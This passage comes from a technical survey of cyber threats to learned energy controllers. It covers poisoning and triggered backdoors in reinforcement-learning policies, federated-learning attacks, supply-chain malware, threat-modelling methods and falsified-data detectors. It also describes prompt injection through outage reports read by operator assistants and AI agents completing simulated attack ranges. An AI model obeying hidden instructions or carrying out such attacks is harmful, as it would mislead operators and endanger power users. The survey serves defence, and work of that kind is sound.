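The defence removes the trajectories that most influence the adjustment. It is well suited to this attack, since an attacker with few trajectories needs each one to have a large influence. It might also remove genuine but unusual data that the agent needs to learn from, such as customers' behaviour in a heatwave.

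Attackers can also interfere with the actions a policy takes during training or with how its environment responds, according to the overview in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026). In energy pricing, the environment includes the customers, so a group of them could mislead the agent by reacting unusually to its prices while it learns.

### Backdoors that wait for a trigger

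A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in its inputs. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) proposes a defence that runs while a policy is operating. The paper distinguishes instant triggers, such as an unusual value at one time step, from sequential triggers, which unfold over several steps. For a battery policy, an instant trigger might be a particular combination of price and demand, and a sequential trigger might be four unusual prices in a row.

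An attacker with access to training can insert a trigger into some observations and raise the reward for the desired action whenever the trigger appears. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) develops a general method for doing this in reinforcement learning. The attacker may need to alter very few observations, because some influence the policy much more than others. *PNAct* (2025) points out that a company that outsources training or downloads a finished policy gives its supplier all the access needed for such an attack.

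Policies trained to respect safety constraints can still contain backdoors. *PNAct* implants backdoors in such policies, and *Backdoor Attacks on Safe Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Cyber–Physical Systems*, by Jiang, Liu and Kong, investigates a similar weakness.

An attacker can also add a backdoor to a finished policy. Younesi, Lucia and Youssef (2026), in *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems*, simulated a shop robot whose controller has about 100,000 parameters. They attached a separate network with about 4,600 parameters, which multiplies the controller's wheel speeds by a number $m$. Normally $m$ is 1, so the speeds don't change. When the robot reaches a particular position near its charging station, $m$ takes another value, and the robot stops or accelerates dangerously. The attacker has to tamper with the software once, for example through an update, but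 needs no access during the attack because the robot returns to the station in normal operation.

Testing is unlikely to find such a narrow trigger by chance. Suppose a backdoor in a battery policy requires the charge and the demand each to lie within a specific 1% of their range during one specific quarter-hour of the day. If all values were independent and equally likely, the trigger would occur about once in 960,000 time steps, or once in 27 years. A year-long simulated test would have less than a 4% chance of finding it. Younesi and colleagues add that a well-known tool for finding backdoors in image classifiers is poorly suited to controllers with continuous outputs, because it looks for triggers tied to separate output categories.

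The attacker's main difficulty may be producing the trigger in a real system. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) notes that attackers can usually manipulate only some of a policy's inputs. For instance, an attacker who can falsify a battery's price feed may be unable to change its charge reading, and a backdoor that worked at one charge level may fail at another. The paper presents triggers that are less affected by this problem and tests them on a small physical robot.

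### Backdoors in energy systems

Most published evidence on backdoors in energy systems concerns models that supply information to a controller or operator. *Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks on Power System Fault Localization* (2022) planted a backdoor in a model that locates faults. Younesi and colleagues describe another in the attack detectors of grid relays, the devices that disconnect faulty equipment. The trigger makes the detector mistake false data for a real fault, so the relay disconnects equipment unnecessarily.

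In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) developed GridTroj, a backdoor attack on models that forecast solar power and other local generation. When the trigger appears in past readings, the model produces a false forecast, which a conventional optimiser then uses to run the local network.

To design the false forecast, GridTroj first finds the hours in which an error would most harm the optimiser's results. It then searches past data for real patterns that would be especially harmful at those hours and adjusts them, within a limit, to increase the harm. Starting from real patterns helps keep the forecast plausible. In simulations of three network-operation tasks, GridTroj caused more disruption than earlier methods, which planted a simple false pattern without considering its effect on the optimiser. As in Kortmann and Cramer's factory simulation, the size of the forecast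 error was a poor predictor of the damage.

The attacker needs access twice, once to poison the training data and again during operation to put the trigger into the readings, although Chen, Xie and colleagues call this a black-box attack.

No published experiment appears to have planted a triggered backdoor in a reinforcement-learning policy that runs a battery, a building or a power grid. The successful attacks on robot policies suggest that it would be possible, but they do not show how much physical damage it would cause. The closest work on controllers themselves is *BADControl* (2026), which poisons the data that engineers use to tune two standard types of conventional controller. The tuned system then overreacts to disturbances at one chosen frequency, and a test that omits that frequency would miss the flaw.

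### Malicious updates in federated learning

In federated learning, sites train a shared model without pooling their data. Each site trains a copy on its own readings and sends the resulting parameters $w_i$ to a server, which averages them:

$$w_{\text{shared}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i$$

The server does not see households' electricity readings, which keeps them private but also prevents the server from checking them. An attacker needs to control only one participating site.

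In *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks*, Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on federated learning using half-hourly data from 20 Australian homes. The models forecast demand, solar output and the difference between the two. The researchers paired the homes at random for training, with one attacker in each pair. The attacker altered its own energy readings by adding either random noise or errors generated by a second neural network trained to make the forecasts worse.

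At the highest setting, the learned errors raised the honest homes' forecast error by 131% for solar output and 46% for demand. Random noise of the same maximum size raised it by 41% for solar output and 20% for demand. Sievers and colleagues suggest that solar forecasts worsened more because solar output follows a similar pattern at every home, so an error learned at one home more easily affects another.

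A backdoor attack in the same study altered only the training readings from 10:30 to 12:30. It raised the solar forecast error by 48% in those hours, but also by 25% during the rest of the day, so it was not well hidden. The demand forecast error rose by 9% in those hours and by 2% during the rest of the day. A whole-day average might hide the increase in demand error, but checking each hour separately could reveal it because the trigger is a time of day and recurs daily.

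The next table shows how well several defences worked against the learned errors. Each figure is the change in the honest homes' forecast error compared with a shared model that was not attacked. The backdoor columns cover only the targeted hours. They come from separate runs, so the undefended figures differ slightly from those above.

| Defence | Poisoning, demand | Poisoning, solar | Backdoor, demand | Backdoor, solar |
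|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +46% | +131% | +10% | +45% |
| Groups of five homes | +1% | +35% | −4% | +14% |
| Less weight for inaccurate models | +4% | +2% | +13% | +10% |
| Further training at each home | −11% | −2% | −4% | 0% |
| All three | −17% | +1% | −12% | +1% |

Giving less weight to inaccurate models worked well against poisoning but did not help with the demand backdoor, probably because a model that is wrong for only two hours a day still looks accurate overall. Further training on each home's own data was the best single defence. Some of its benefit may be unrelated to security, since this training could improve forecasts even without an attack. The study does not separate the two effects.

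Pairs are also close to a worst case, because the attacker supplies half of the shared model. In a simple average over 1,000 homes, one attacker would supply 0.1% and would have to send exaggerated parameters or take over many homes to have much effect. However, Sievers and colleagues did not test attackers who work together. They measured forecast errors but not the losses these would cause for a battery or grid relying on the forecasts.

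### Stolen models and revealing explanations

Model theft means building a copy of a model from its inputs and outputs, as Broda-Milian and colleagues did with a battery policy. An attacker can use the copy to develop attacks without the operator noticing repeated queries. Validation cannot detect theft because the model does not change, but the attacker needs many recorded decisions to make a good copy. Related attacks extract information about the training data, which for a household model could reveal when people are at home.

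Explanations of a model's decisions can make copying and attacking it easier. SHAP, a common explanation method, estimates how much each input contributed to an output. For the simple policy described earlier, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, and with independent inputs, the contribution of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i-\bar{x}_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the current reading and $\bar{x}_i$ is its average. If demand is 40 kW, its average is 30 kW and its contribution is 0.2, then its weight must be 0.02 per kW. One explanation can therefore reveal all 31 weights of a policy with 31 inputs, provided that no reading equals its average. Estimating them through queries would take 62. An explanation of a neural network gives only an approximate picture, but it can still show an attacker which few meters are worth falsifying.

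*Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Sánchez Collado, 2026), a dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, reports experiments in which model explanations helped attackers to choose false inputs, poison training data efficiently and copy models. The targets included systems that detect intruders, recognise power-quality problems and inspect industrial images. None was a learned controller, so applying these results to dispatch is an inference.

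The dissertation connects the risk to the European Union's AI Act, which requires transparency and human oversight for high-risk systems, including those in energy networks. Operators may have to share explanations with auditors and contractors, and each extra recipient gives an attacker another place to obtain them. Withholding explanations from control-room staff, however, could make it harder for them to notice that a controller is relying on a faulty sensor. Restricting who can request detailed explanations, and recording each request, seems a better compromise. Sánchez Collado also tested a defence that spreads a model's reliance across more inputs, so that knowing the most important ones is less useful to an attacker, and found that it improved robustness with little extra computation.

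Research on these attacks is still limited and hard to check. In an earlier survey of 34 papers on attacks against learned models in smart grids, Sánchez, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2024) found one paper that used explanations. Four papers included their attack code, and several attempts to run published code failed because files were missing or software was incompatible.

### Compromised servers, libraries and updates

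An attacker who can write to a controller's server can replace the policy, alter its commands or switch it off without poisoning its training data. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a survey from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Smith and Ingram (2025) conclude that conventional attacks on AI systems are often more practical than mathematical ones, assuming the attacker already has access. The methods that gave attackers access to the Polish wind farms would work equally well against a learned controller.

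Poisoning makes more sense for an attacker who can reach the data but not the server, for example when training data comes from thousands of homes. It delays the damage and makes the cause harder to trace. But the attacker has to wait for the next training run, and cleaning the data or retraining the model may remove the effect.

Learned controllers also depend on software that their owners did not write. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The files used a format that can run hidden code when opened, and Smith and Ingram report that similar files were still appearing a year later. In late 2022, attackers published a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Some installations downloaded the false version, which collected user names and private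 files.

Developers often compress models to fit small processors like those in home equipment. Smith and Ingram describe attacks in which this compression activates harmful behaviour. Even careful tests of the original model may miss that behaviour, so engineers need to test the compressed version too.

Smith and Ingram recommend checking digital signatures and testing downloaded models in isolation. A valid signature shows that a file has not changed since the vendor signed it. It does not protect against an attacker who compromised the vendor's training data or software before the signing, so a signed update could carry the flaw to every battery in a fleet.

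### Instructions hidden in text

Language-model assistants for operators are also open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the assistant reads. An outage report, for example, could contain a sentence telling the assistant to leave a failed line out of its summary. The attacker needs only a way to get text into the assistant's sources, such as a contractor's report or an email. Tests with ordinary documents would not reveal the weakness. Smith and Ingram cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that could have leaked data through the documents it consulted. They advise limiting what such systems can do automatically. An assistant with permission to change settings or run commands could act on a hidden instruction before anyone reads it, whereas an operator misled by a summary can still check the original reports.

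## Methods for building a threat model

The four preceding sections describe more attacks than any one site could defend against at once. A threat model narrows them to those that matter for a particular installation. Analysts usually build one in six steps: they draw the system, list the threats to each part, trace each threat to a physical effect, rank the results, choose controls, and revise the model as the system and its attackers change.

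### From the drawing to the revision

The drawing shows components, the data that flows between them, and trust boundaries. Data crosses a trust boundary when it moves between equipment controlled by different people or protected to different standards. A battery with a learned controller has at least three such boundaries: around the battery cabinet, around the site's network, and around the vendor's servers, which send out new versions of the policy. The drawing should also include the training data and the simulator, since an attacker who tampers with either can corrupt the policy before anyone installs it.

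Many operators cannot make this drawing from their own records, because industrial equipment stays in service for decades and diagrams fall out of date. *From Incomplete Architecture to Quantified Risk* (Huang, Poskitt and Shar, 2026) presents ASTRAL, a tool that uses language models that can read images to rebuild a description of the system from partial diagrams. It then derives threats, attack paths and risk scores. The paper's running example is FrostyGoop, malware discovered in 2024 that left more than 600 apartment buildings in Ukraine without heating for two days. Public reports describe the heating network only in outline, so the tool has to fill in the rest.

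Feedback from 14 security practitioners suggested that ASTRAL was useful and reliable, but it does not show that the rebuilt drawings were correct. If a drawing shows a remote-access device in the wrong place, the threat model may miss the route an attacker would take, so someone still has to check the drawing against the equipment.

The analyst uses the drawing to list ways to misuse each component and each flow that crosses a boundary, then traces what the equipment would do as a result. For a false reading, the analyst works out how the policy would respond, whether anything would limit the command, and what would happen to the building or grid.

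A threat model sometimes has to trace an attack through people and rules. *Cyber Attack and Defense Use Cases for Autonomous and Remote Operations* (Spirito, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a report from Idaho National Laboratory and three universities, considers a small reactor that powers a military base. The reactor has an extra sensor network that informs the operators but cannot control anything. However, the site's rules require operators to reduce the reactor to low power if they log more than five anomalies in an hour. An attacker who generates false alarms could therefore cut the base's power supply without touching the reactor's controls.

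The analyst ranks threats by combining how likely each one is with how much physical harm it could do, then chooses controls for those at the top. The threat model needs revising whenever the installation changes, and Huang, Poskitt and Shar note that models made at the design stage soon become obsolete. Retraining a learned controller is another reason to revise the threat model, because it can change which inputs the policy is sensitive to even when the system diagram stays the same.

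### What the main frameworks contribute and miss

STRIDE, which Microsoft developed for software, is a checklist of six kinds of threat. For a site battery, they might look like this:

- **Spoofing:** a device pretends to be the demand meter.
- **Tampering:** someone changes a reading on its way to the controller.
- **Repudiation:** nobody can establish who changed a setting.
- **Information disclosure:** an outsider copies the policy.
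- **Denial of service:** commands stop reaching the inverter.
- **Elevation of privilege:** a maintenance account gains the right to replace the policy.

A variant, STRIDE-LM, adds lateral movement, in which an attacker moves from one compromised device to the next, as happened between a Polish wind farm and a heating plant. The checklist is quick to use and makes it harder to overlook a whole class of threat, but it does not describe what happens to the equipment. It classes both a 1% error and a 100% error in a charge reading as tampering, and does not identify inputs where a 1% error would reverse the policy's decision.

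MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that attackers have used, with a separate version for industrial control systems. In August 2026, US agencies used ATT&CK version 19 to describe an active campaign against Siemens programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are small industrial computers that run equipment, in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026). The techniques they list include changing a controller's instructions and disguising malicious software as a monitoring tool. An analyst can check whether each technique would work at a given site and whether anyone would notice it. But the catalogue depends on past attacks, so it has little to draw on for learned energy controllers.

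ATLAS, also from MITRE, applies the same format to AI. It covers techniques such as poisoning training data, copying a model and choosing inputs that mislead it. Its case studies mostly involve classifiers, language models and online services, so it is a better guide to how attackers corrupt or steal a policy than to what a corrupted policy does to a battery. Most realistic attacks on a learned controller would combine techniques from both catalogues. For example, an intruder might log in with a default password, which is listed in ATT&CK, and then copy the policy, which is listed in ATLAS.

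The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in March 2025. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. These categories help an analyst state exactly what a published experiment assumed, such as whether the attacker knew the policy's parameters. The taxonomy does not include a procedure for finding threats at a site. It is also better suited to models that make one prediction at a time than to controllers whose errors build up over many steps.

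An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and breaks it down into the conditions needed to reach it. An attacker who wants to overload a site's grid connection, for example, can alter the battery's commands, falsify the policy's inputs, or replace the policy. The first two routes require access to the site network. Altering commands also requires knowledge of the command format, and falsifying inputs requires some knowledge of the policy. The tree shows that keeping the attacker off the site network blocks both of these routes. Attack trees represent time poorly, so an attacker who watches the battery's response and adjusts the false readings every 15 minutes does not fit well into a fixed set of branches. A tree based on an incomplete drawing of the system will also be incomplete.

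System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method that Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, begins with the losses to avoid and looks for control actions that could cause them. A controller can cause harm by failing to take a necessary action, taking an action in the wrong circumstances, taking it too early or too late, or continuing it for too long. For example, charging the battery at full power is safe at 3 a.m. but may overload the connection at 7 p.m.

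System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) suits learned controllers because the analyst does not need to know why a policy chose an action. It also treats a broken sensor, a badly trained policy and an attack as possible causes of the same hazard. But in its basic form, STPA does not identify how an attacker would get in or how likely that is, and it relies on the analyst to think of the dangerous circumstances.

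For a learned energy controller, it makes sense to start with hazards, so that each threat listed is tied to physical harm. The analyst can then use STRIDE, ATT&CK and ATLAS to identify attack routes to those hazards, and an attack tree to show which routes share a step.

### Applied cases

*Threat analysis of a reinforcement learning trading algorithm* (Patel, 2021) is an early security analysis of learned energy trading. It describes FLEXIMAREX, a Finnish project's prototype of a marketplace where households, companies and energy providers trade promises to raise or lower their consumption. Learned "smartbots" would place the orders. Researchers at F-Secure, a security company, considered five goals an attacker might have and compared how many bots the attacker would have to mislead to achieve each one.

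| Attacker's goal | Bots the attacker must mislead | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Move prices for profit | As few as one | Trading losses |
| Hold one participant to ransom | One | Full battery, wasted energy |
| Damage an energy provider | Many | Costly purchases from competitors, lost reputation |
| Disrupt a regional grid | Many | Power cut for everyone in the region |
| Steal a trading algorithm | None | Lost subscriptions, predictable trades |

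An attacker who needs to influence many bots would do best to falsify the market data that all of them receive, so the analysis recommends protecting the market data, training libraries, training simulator and servers that the bots share.

The treatment of physical harm is much weaker. Patel describes a complete grid failure as a possible outcome, but the analysis does not calculate how many megawatts the misled bots would control or compare that figure with the grid's reserves. It also omits conventional weaknesses in software, hardware and communications, which may well be the easiest for an attacker to exploit.

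Spirito and colleagues consider a wider range of targets in their main example, a fictional system that runs a reactor at a remote site. Its learned models detect events, predict what will happen next and choose a strategy, and the system then sends commands to the plant. The targets include the data, algorithms and interfaces, as well as the programming tools and the people who build the models. For each target, the assessors work out how someone could subvert it, what abilities that would take, and which controls would help.

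They estimate that feeding the system false sensor data takes a high level of skill, while altering its commands takes a medium level. A single wrong reading would look like a failed sensor, so the attacker would have to falsify several readings in a coordinated way. Someone altering commands could practise on publicly available reactor simulators and would mainly need to stay below the alarm thresholds.

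These ratings are expert judgements about an imaginary plant, and they do not apply to smaller systems. A site battery often lacks overlapping sensors, so falsifying a reading there may be as easy as altering a command.

A written threat model can also be the starting point for a simulation. *Learning new attack vectors from misuse cases with deep reinforcement learning* (Veith, Wellßow and Uslar, 2023) uses misuse cases, which are structured descriptions of unwanted events that include who causes them, the steps involved and the worst outcome. The paper's software turns parts of a misuse case into a simulated experiment in which a learning agent plays the attacker.

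They wrote two misuse cases and simulated one. In that case, an attacker controls three of the nine solar plants on a local network. The plants' inverters can raise the voltage by supplying reactive power or lower it by absorbing reactive power. The known attack switches between maximum supply and maximum absorption. Before each switch, it waits for other inverters to compensate, so that their correction adds to the next voltage change.

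Veith and colleagues rewarded the learning agents for imitating this pattern. One agent found a simpler strategy, holding its inverters at nearly constant settings. With realistic sunlight, this kept the voltage outside a 4% band around its normal level in 93% of readings, compared with 98% for the scripted attack. The researchers consider the steady version potentially more dangerous because it avoids the abrupt changes that would alert an operator. That seems doubtful, since the median voltage was about 11% too high, which anyone measuring it would notice.

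The experiment shows that a learning agent can find a variant missing from the written description, and that inverters can cause harm without exceeding their ratings. The size of the harm is less certain, because the paper gives the plants' capacity as 8.2 to 16.9 kilowatts. Plants that small should barely affect the voltage of a medium-voltage network, so the correct unit may be megawatts.

The misuse case they did not simulate may be the more instructive one for analysts. A group of customers charges its cars at the same time to create congestion, and the grid operator then pays the group to stop. A STRIDE review could easily miss this threat because nobody breaks into anything or sends a false message. An analysis that starts from the loss (an operator paying for congestion that customers created on purpose) would be more likely to find it.

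### Attack paths proposed by language models

Tracing every attack route by hand becomes impractical in a large network. In *LLM-Guided Cyber-Physical Attack Path Identification in Smart Grids*, Elshazly, Roberts and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could propose the routes. They linked communication routers to the 14 connection points of a standard test grid. They then gave three fairly small open models from 2024 a text description of this system and asked each to list STRIDE threats, match them to ATT&CK techniques, rank the most critical parts, and propose paths from a router to physical equipment. They averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

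For comparison, they simulated the failure of each router and each connection point in turn and calculated an impact score:

$$I(n)=w_1\,\mathrm{PoDN}(n)+w_2\,\mathrm{DamP}(n)+w_3\,\mathrm{DamC}(n)$$

PoDN is the share of demand that the grid can no longer serve after part $n$ fails. DamP and DamC measure the loss of efficiency in the power network and the communication network, and the weights $w$ set the importance of each term. The language models were never given these scores.

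Without the threat reports, the models' three top-ranked routers included on average about one of the three most critical (33%). With the reports, the overlap rose to between 66% and 100%, depending on the model. For the electrical connection points, the overlap between the models' top seven and the seven most critical reached about 85%, but a random choice would average 50% because there are only 14 points.

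Complete paths were harder to match, and at most 48% of the proposed paths had the same steps in the same order as a reference path. An algorithm had generated the reference paths by combining the impact scores with STRIDE and ATT&CK scores and choosing each step partly at random. The 48% therefore measures agreement with another method, not the share of paths that a real attacker could use. Some of the agreement may arise because both methods rely on the same kind of threat information.

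A more basic problem for learned control is that the reference ranking is based on simulating parts that stop working. A router that forwards false readings still counts as working in such a simulation. The router whose failure cuts off the most demand may not be the one through which false data would do the most harm, and finding the most harmful router would require a simulation that includes the policy's response.

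The language models took 40 to 90 seconds per path, compared with around 350 seconds for the reference method. The failure simulation took about 180 of the 350 seconds, and an operator could reuse its results for every path in the same grid. Excluding the simulation reduces the time saving from the reported 75–85% to roughly 45–77%.

Elshazly and colleagues leave larger grids to future work. A real network has far more routes for a language model to mix up, and the 14-point grid is a public benchmark, so it may have been in the models' training data. Newer models may perform much better. On this evidence, engineers could use a language model to suggest routes to check, but its list would be a poor basis for ruling out other routes.

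### A worked example for a site battery

Suppose a company installs a 200 kWh battery like the one simulated for the Portuguese site. The battery has a 100 kW inverter, and the site's grid connection is rated at 150 kW. The building uses 90 kW in the evening, and the company relies on the battery to run essential equipment during a power cut. A learned policy runs on a device on the site network, and the vendor sends the same policy to 5,000 similar batteries.

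Software in the controller already keeps commands within the limits set by the inverter's rating and the reported state of charge, and the battery's own electronics protect its cells. Neither accounts for the 150 kW limit of the connection, and the policy may not either if its reward contained only the electricity bill.

| Threat | Entry point | What the attacker must know | Physical effect | Existing limit | Remaining risk |
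|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered commands | Link from controller to inverter | Command format | Battery charges at 100 kW in the evening and the site draws 190 kW | Battery electronics, which protect only the cells | Main breaker trips and the site loses power |
| Blocked messages | Site network | Almost nothing | Inverter follows its last order until the battery is full or empty | Battery electronics | No backup in a power cut |
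| False charge reading | Site network | Normal range of values | A nearly empty battery appears full and the policy keeps discharging it | Controller software, which uses the same false reading, and battery electronics | No backup in a power cut |
| Small errors in many inputs | Data entering the controller | Policy's parameters, or a good copy of it | Policy charges when it should discharge | Inverter's power rating | Overloaded connection |
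| Falsified training reward | Vendor's training system | How the vendor calculates the reward | Policy learns to charge at peak times | Vendor's own tests | Repeated overloads until the vendor retrains the policy |
| Malicious policy update | Vendor's update server | Vendor's systems and signing process | Thousands of batteries start charging together | Signature check and each battery's electronics | Sudden rise in demand on the grid |

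To rank these threats, the next table scores their likelihood and impact from 1 (lowest) to 4. An impact of 1 means a higher bill, 2 means lost backup, 3 means a site without power and 4 means a disturbance beyond the site. The likelihoods are guesses for this example.

The last two columns are for an inverter that enforces its own limits. It measures the battery's charge and the site's total draw over separate wiring, keeps the draw below 150 kW, holds back a fifth of the battery's energy for power cuts, and stops if commands no longer arrive.

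| Threat | Likelihood | Impact now | Score now | Impact with inverter limits | Score with inverter limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered commands | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Blocked messages | 4 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| False charge reading | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Small errors in many inputs | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Malicious policy update | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Falsified training reward | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

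Altered commands no longer top the list because the inverter now charges at no more than 60 kW while the building uses 90 kW. The attacker could still cost the company about €44 a day at the Portuguese tariff by making the inverter charge fully at peak prices and discharge at night, the opposite of what the policy should do.

The malicious update rises from fifth place to joint first. If 5,000 batteries are covering their buildings' evening demand and all switch to charging, each site's draw jumps from zero to 190 kW without the inverter limits and to 150 kW with them. The limits therefore reduce the total increase only from 950 MW to 750 MW. In Maksud and Lakshminarayana's simulation of Great Britain without grid batteries, a 950 MW increase would push the frequency below its legal limit, and a 750 MW increase would still push it out of its normal range. Every inverter would be operating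 within its limits, as in the voltage experiment by Veith and colleagues.

Blocked messages and the malicious update now both score 4, although blocked messages leave a battery idle, losing about €19 a day in savings, while the update could disturb a national grid. The impact scores only rank outcomes. An impact of 4 is not four times as bad as an impact of 1, so multiplying impact by likelihood gives a number with no clear meaning. Sorting threats by impact first, then by likelihood where impacts are similar, avoids this problem. Scores based on threat categories have the same problem. In one of their comparison methods, Elshazly and colleagues gave denial of service half the weight of elevation of privilege, regardless of what the device did.

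The improvement also depends on who can change the inverter's settings. If the vendor's update can rewrite them, an attacker who controls the update can remove the limits first, so the last two columns no longer apply to that threat.

### Estimating likelihood as attackers gain AI

There are no public records of attacks on learned energy controllers from which to estimate their likelihood, as insurers do with records of past fires. A period without incidents is only weak evidence that attacks are rare. If 1,000 batteries run for three years without an attack, the true rate could still be as high as one attack per 1,000 batteries per year, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the fleet of 5,000 would face five attacks a year. Even this calculation assumes that attackers strike at random and do not change their behaviour.

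Analysts therefore often use the skill and money an attack requires as a substitute. Spirito and colleagues divide attackers into three classes. The least capable have up to about $10,000 and rely largely on tools others wrote. The middle class develops its own tools, and the most capable may spend $1 billion or more and can plant weaknesses in the equipment they target.

AI is making the first two classes less distinct. In their August 2026 advisory, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA report that attackers were using AI to write attack scripts for industrial controllers in the United States, including in the energy sector. The agencies say this dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed for an attack. They judged that the attackers were probably still exploring targets and preparing, and the advisory describes no physical damage.

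Tests from the same year also support this. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that the security company Frenos asked ten AI models to plan attacks on industrial systems. Three produced a successful plan in about 90% of attempts. Three others, which Frenos also considered leading models, succeeded in only 18% to 32% of attempts. The models had information about the target and did not carry out their plans.

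Booz Allen, a consulting firm, went further and let AI agents act in an isolated industrial laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the agents met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a compromised device at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. Both companies sell security services and stand to gain from alarming results, but government tests show a similar trend.

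The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a simulated industrial attack called Cooling Tower. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it because it got stuck in the office-computing part. AISI later reported that by May a newer version had succeeded in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the model started with access to it.

*Cooling Tower* has seven steps, as described in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. If an attacker completes each of $n$ steps with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds with probability

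$$P=p^{\,n}$$

An attack that succeeds three times in ten over seven steps has a success rate of about 84% per step. If that rate rose to 95%, the chance of completing the attack would rise to 70%. A modest improvement at each step can therefore make a long attack much more likely to succeed, and a likelihood score from a year earlier may be badly out of date.

AI models can now break into hardened networks too. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted weakness. They succeeded in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public versions. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that, after the result, Britain's National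 Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

Zero Energy simulates an office network and, despite its name, contains no power equipment. In the battery example, it is therefore most relevant to the vendor, whose update and training servers sit on a similar network. A likelihood of 1 for the malicious update now looks too low. Raising it to 2 would double the score to 8 and make that threat clearly the highest-ranked once the inverter enforces its limits.

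AI help would change the other likelihoods by different amounts. Blocking messages never took much skill, so its score should hardly change. Adding small errors to many inputs scored low partly because few people can copy a policy and calculate the errors. AI can do much of that work, so this score should rise, although the attacker would still need access to the site network and enough recorded decisions to make the copy. The size of the rise is a guess, because none of the 2026 tests described here involved a learned controller. Analysts can make such guesses easier to correct by writing down the reason for each score. A score that is low because few attackers have the skill needs review after every major AI release, while one that is low because a network connection is missing stays valid until someone adds the connection.

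## Detecting falsified data

A detector turns incoming data into a score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The residual test in state estimation works this way, but it only checks whether readings from one moment agree with each other. Other detectors use independent sensors, recent history, patterns learned from past data, or the system's response to a small deliberate change.

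| Detector | Input | Decision rule | Computing cost | Attacks it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical check | Readings linked by a physical law, ideally from separately wired sensors | Alarm if they disagree by more than ordinary error | A few sums, or a full state estimate for a large grid | False values that all agree |
| Check over time | Recent values of a reading | Alarm if forecast errors build up | A few sums per reading | Slow drifts, replayed recordings |
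| Learned detector | Many readings or messages | Alarm if the model's score is too high | Training in advance, then often under a millisecond | Attacks within the learned normal range |
| Active test | A secret change and the measured response | Alarm if the expected response is missing | A short calculation, plus the disturbance to the equipment | Errors added to readings that still contain the response |

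### Physical laws and independent sensors

At a site with a battery and solar panels, the power drawn from the grid must equal the building's demand minus the solar output and the battery's discharge. If these are 90, 10 and 30 kW, the site should draw 50 kW. If an attacker changes the demand reading to 60 kW, the other readings imply a draw of 20 kW, but the grid meter still shows 50 kW. This mismatch does not show which reading is false, and an attacker who can also change the grid meter can hide it.

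Neighbouring devices can also check each other's readings. In *DynaTrust-VVC*, Rafy, Hasan and Srivastava (2026) simulated ten solar inverters regulating voltage on a network with 123 connection points. A passing cloud affects several neighbouring inverters, so an inverter can treat an unusual reading as genuine if its neighbours report the same thing. An attacker can exploit this by falsifying several neighbours' readings at once.

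The proposed detector therefore compares each neighbour's message with a prediction. It estimates how much the voltage at neighbour $j$ should have changed, given the reported changes in active power $p$ and reactive power $q$ nearby:

$$\Delta\hat v_j=\sum_k\left(S^P_{jk}\,\Delta p_k+S^Q_{jk}\,\Delta q_k\right),\qquad \tau_j=\exp\!\left[-\tfrac12\left(\frac{\Delta v_j-\Delta\hat v_j}{0.02}\right)^2\right]$$

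The sensitivities $S$ come from a model of the network, and $\tau_j$ is the weight given to the message. In the simulated attack, three inverters suddenly reported voltages that were too low by 3.5% of the nominal level, with no change in power to explain the drop. This cut the weight of each message from 1 to about 0.22. The weight takes almost six hours to regain half of what it lost.

Without this weighting, the three inverters' false readings agreed with each other, and the detector missed the attack in all 27 test runs. With it, the detector raised the alarm after one minute in every run. Neither version gave a timely alarm when the error grew gradually or the attacker replayed old readings. An error that grows to 3.5% over an hour adds less than 0.06% per minute, well within the 2% tolerance.

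The detector needs little enough computation to run in an inverter. Its neural network, which flags unusual local readings, has only 135 parameters. False alarms are a bigger problem than computation. During a real drop in solar output, the detector wrongly reported an attack in about 11% of inverter-minutes, which means that on average about one of the ten inverters was raising a false alarm.

### Checks of change over time

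A time-based detector forecasts the next reading from the recent trend and measures the error. A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up these errors so that several small ones can trigger an alarm together. One common form is

$$S_t=\max\!\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\frac{|z_t-\hat z_t|}{\sigma}-k\right)$$

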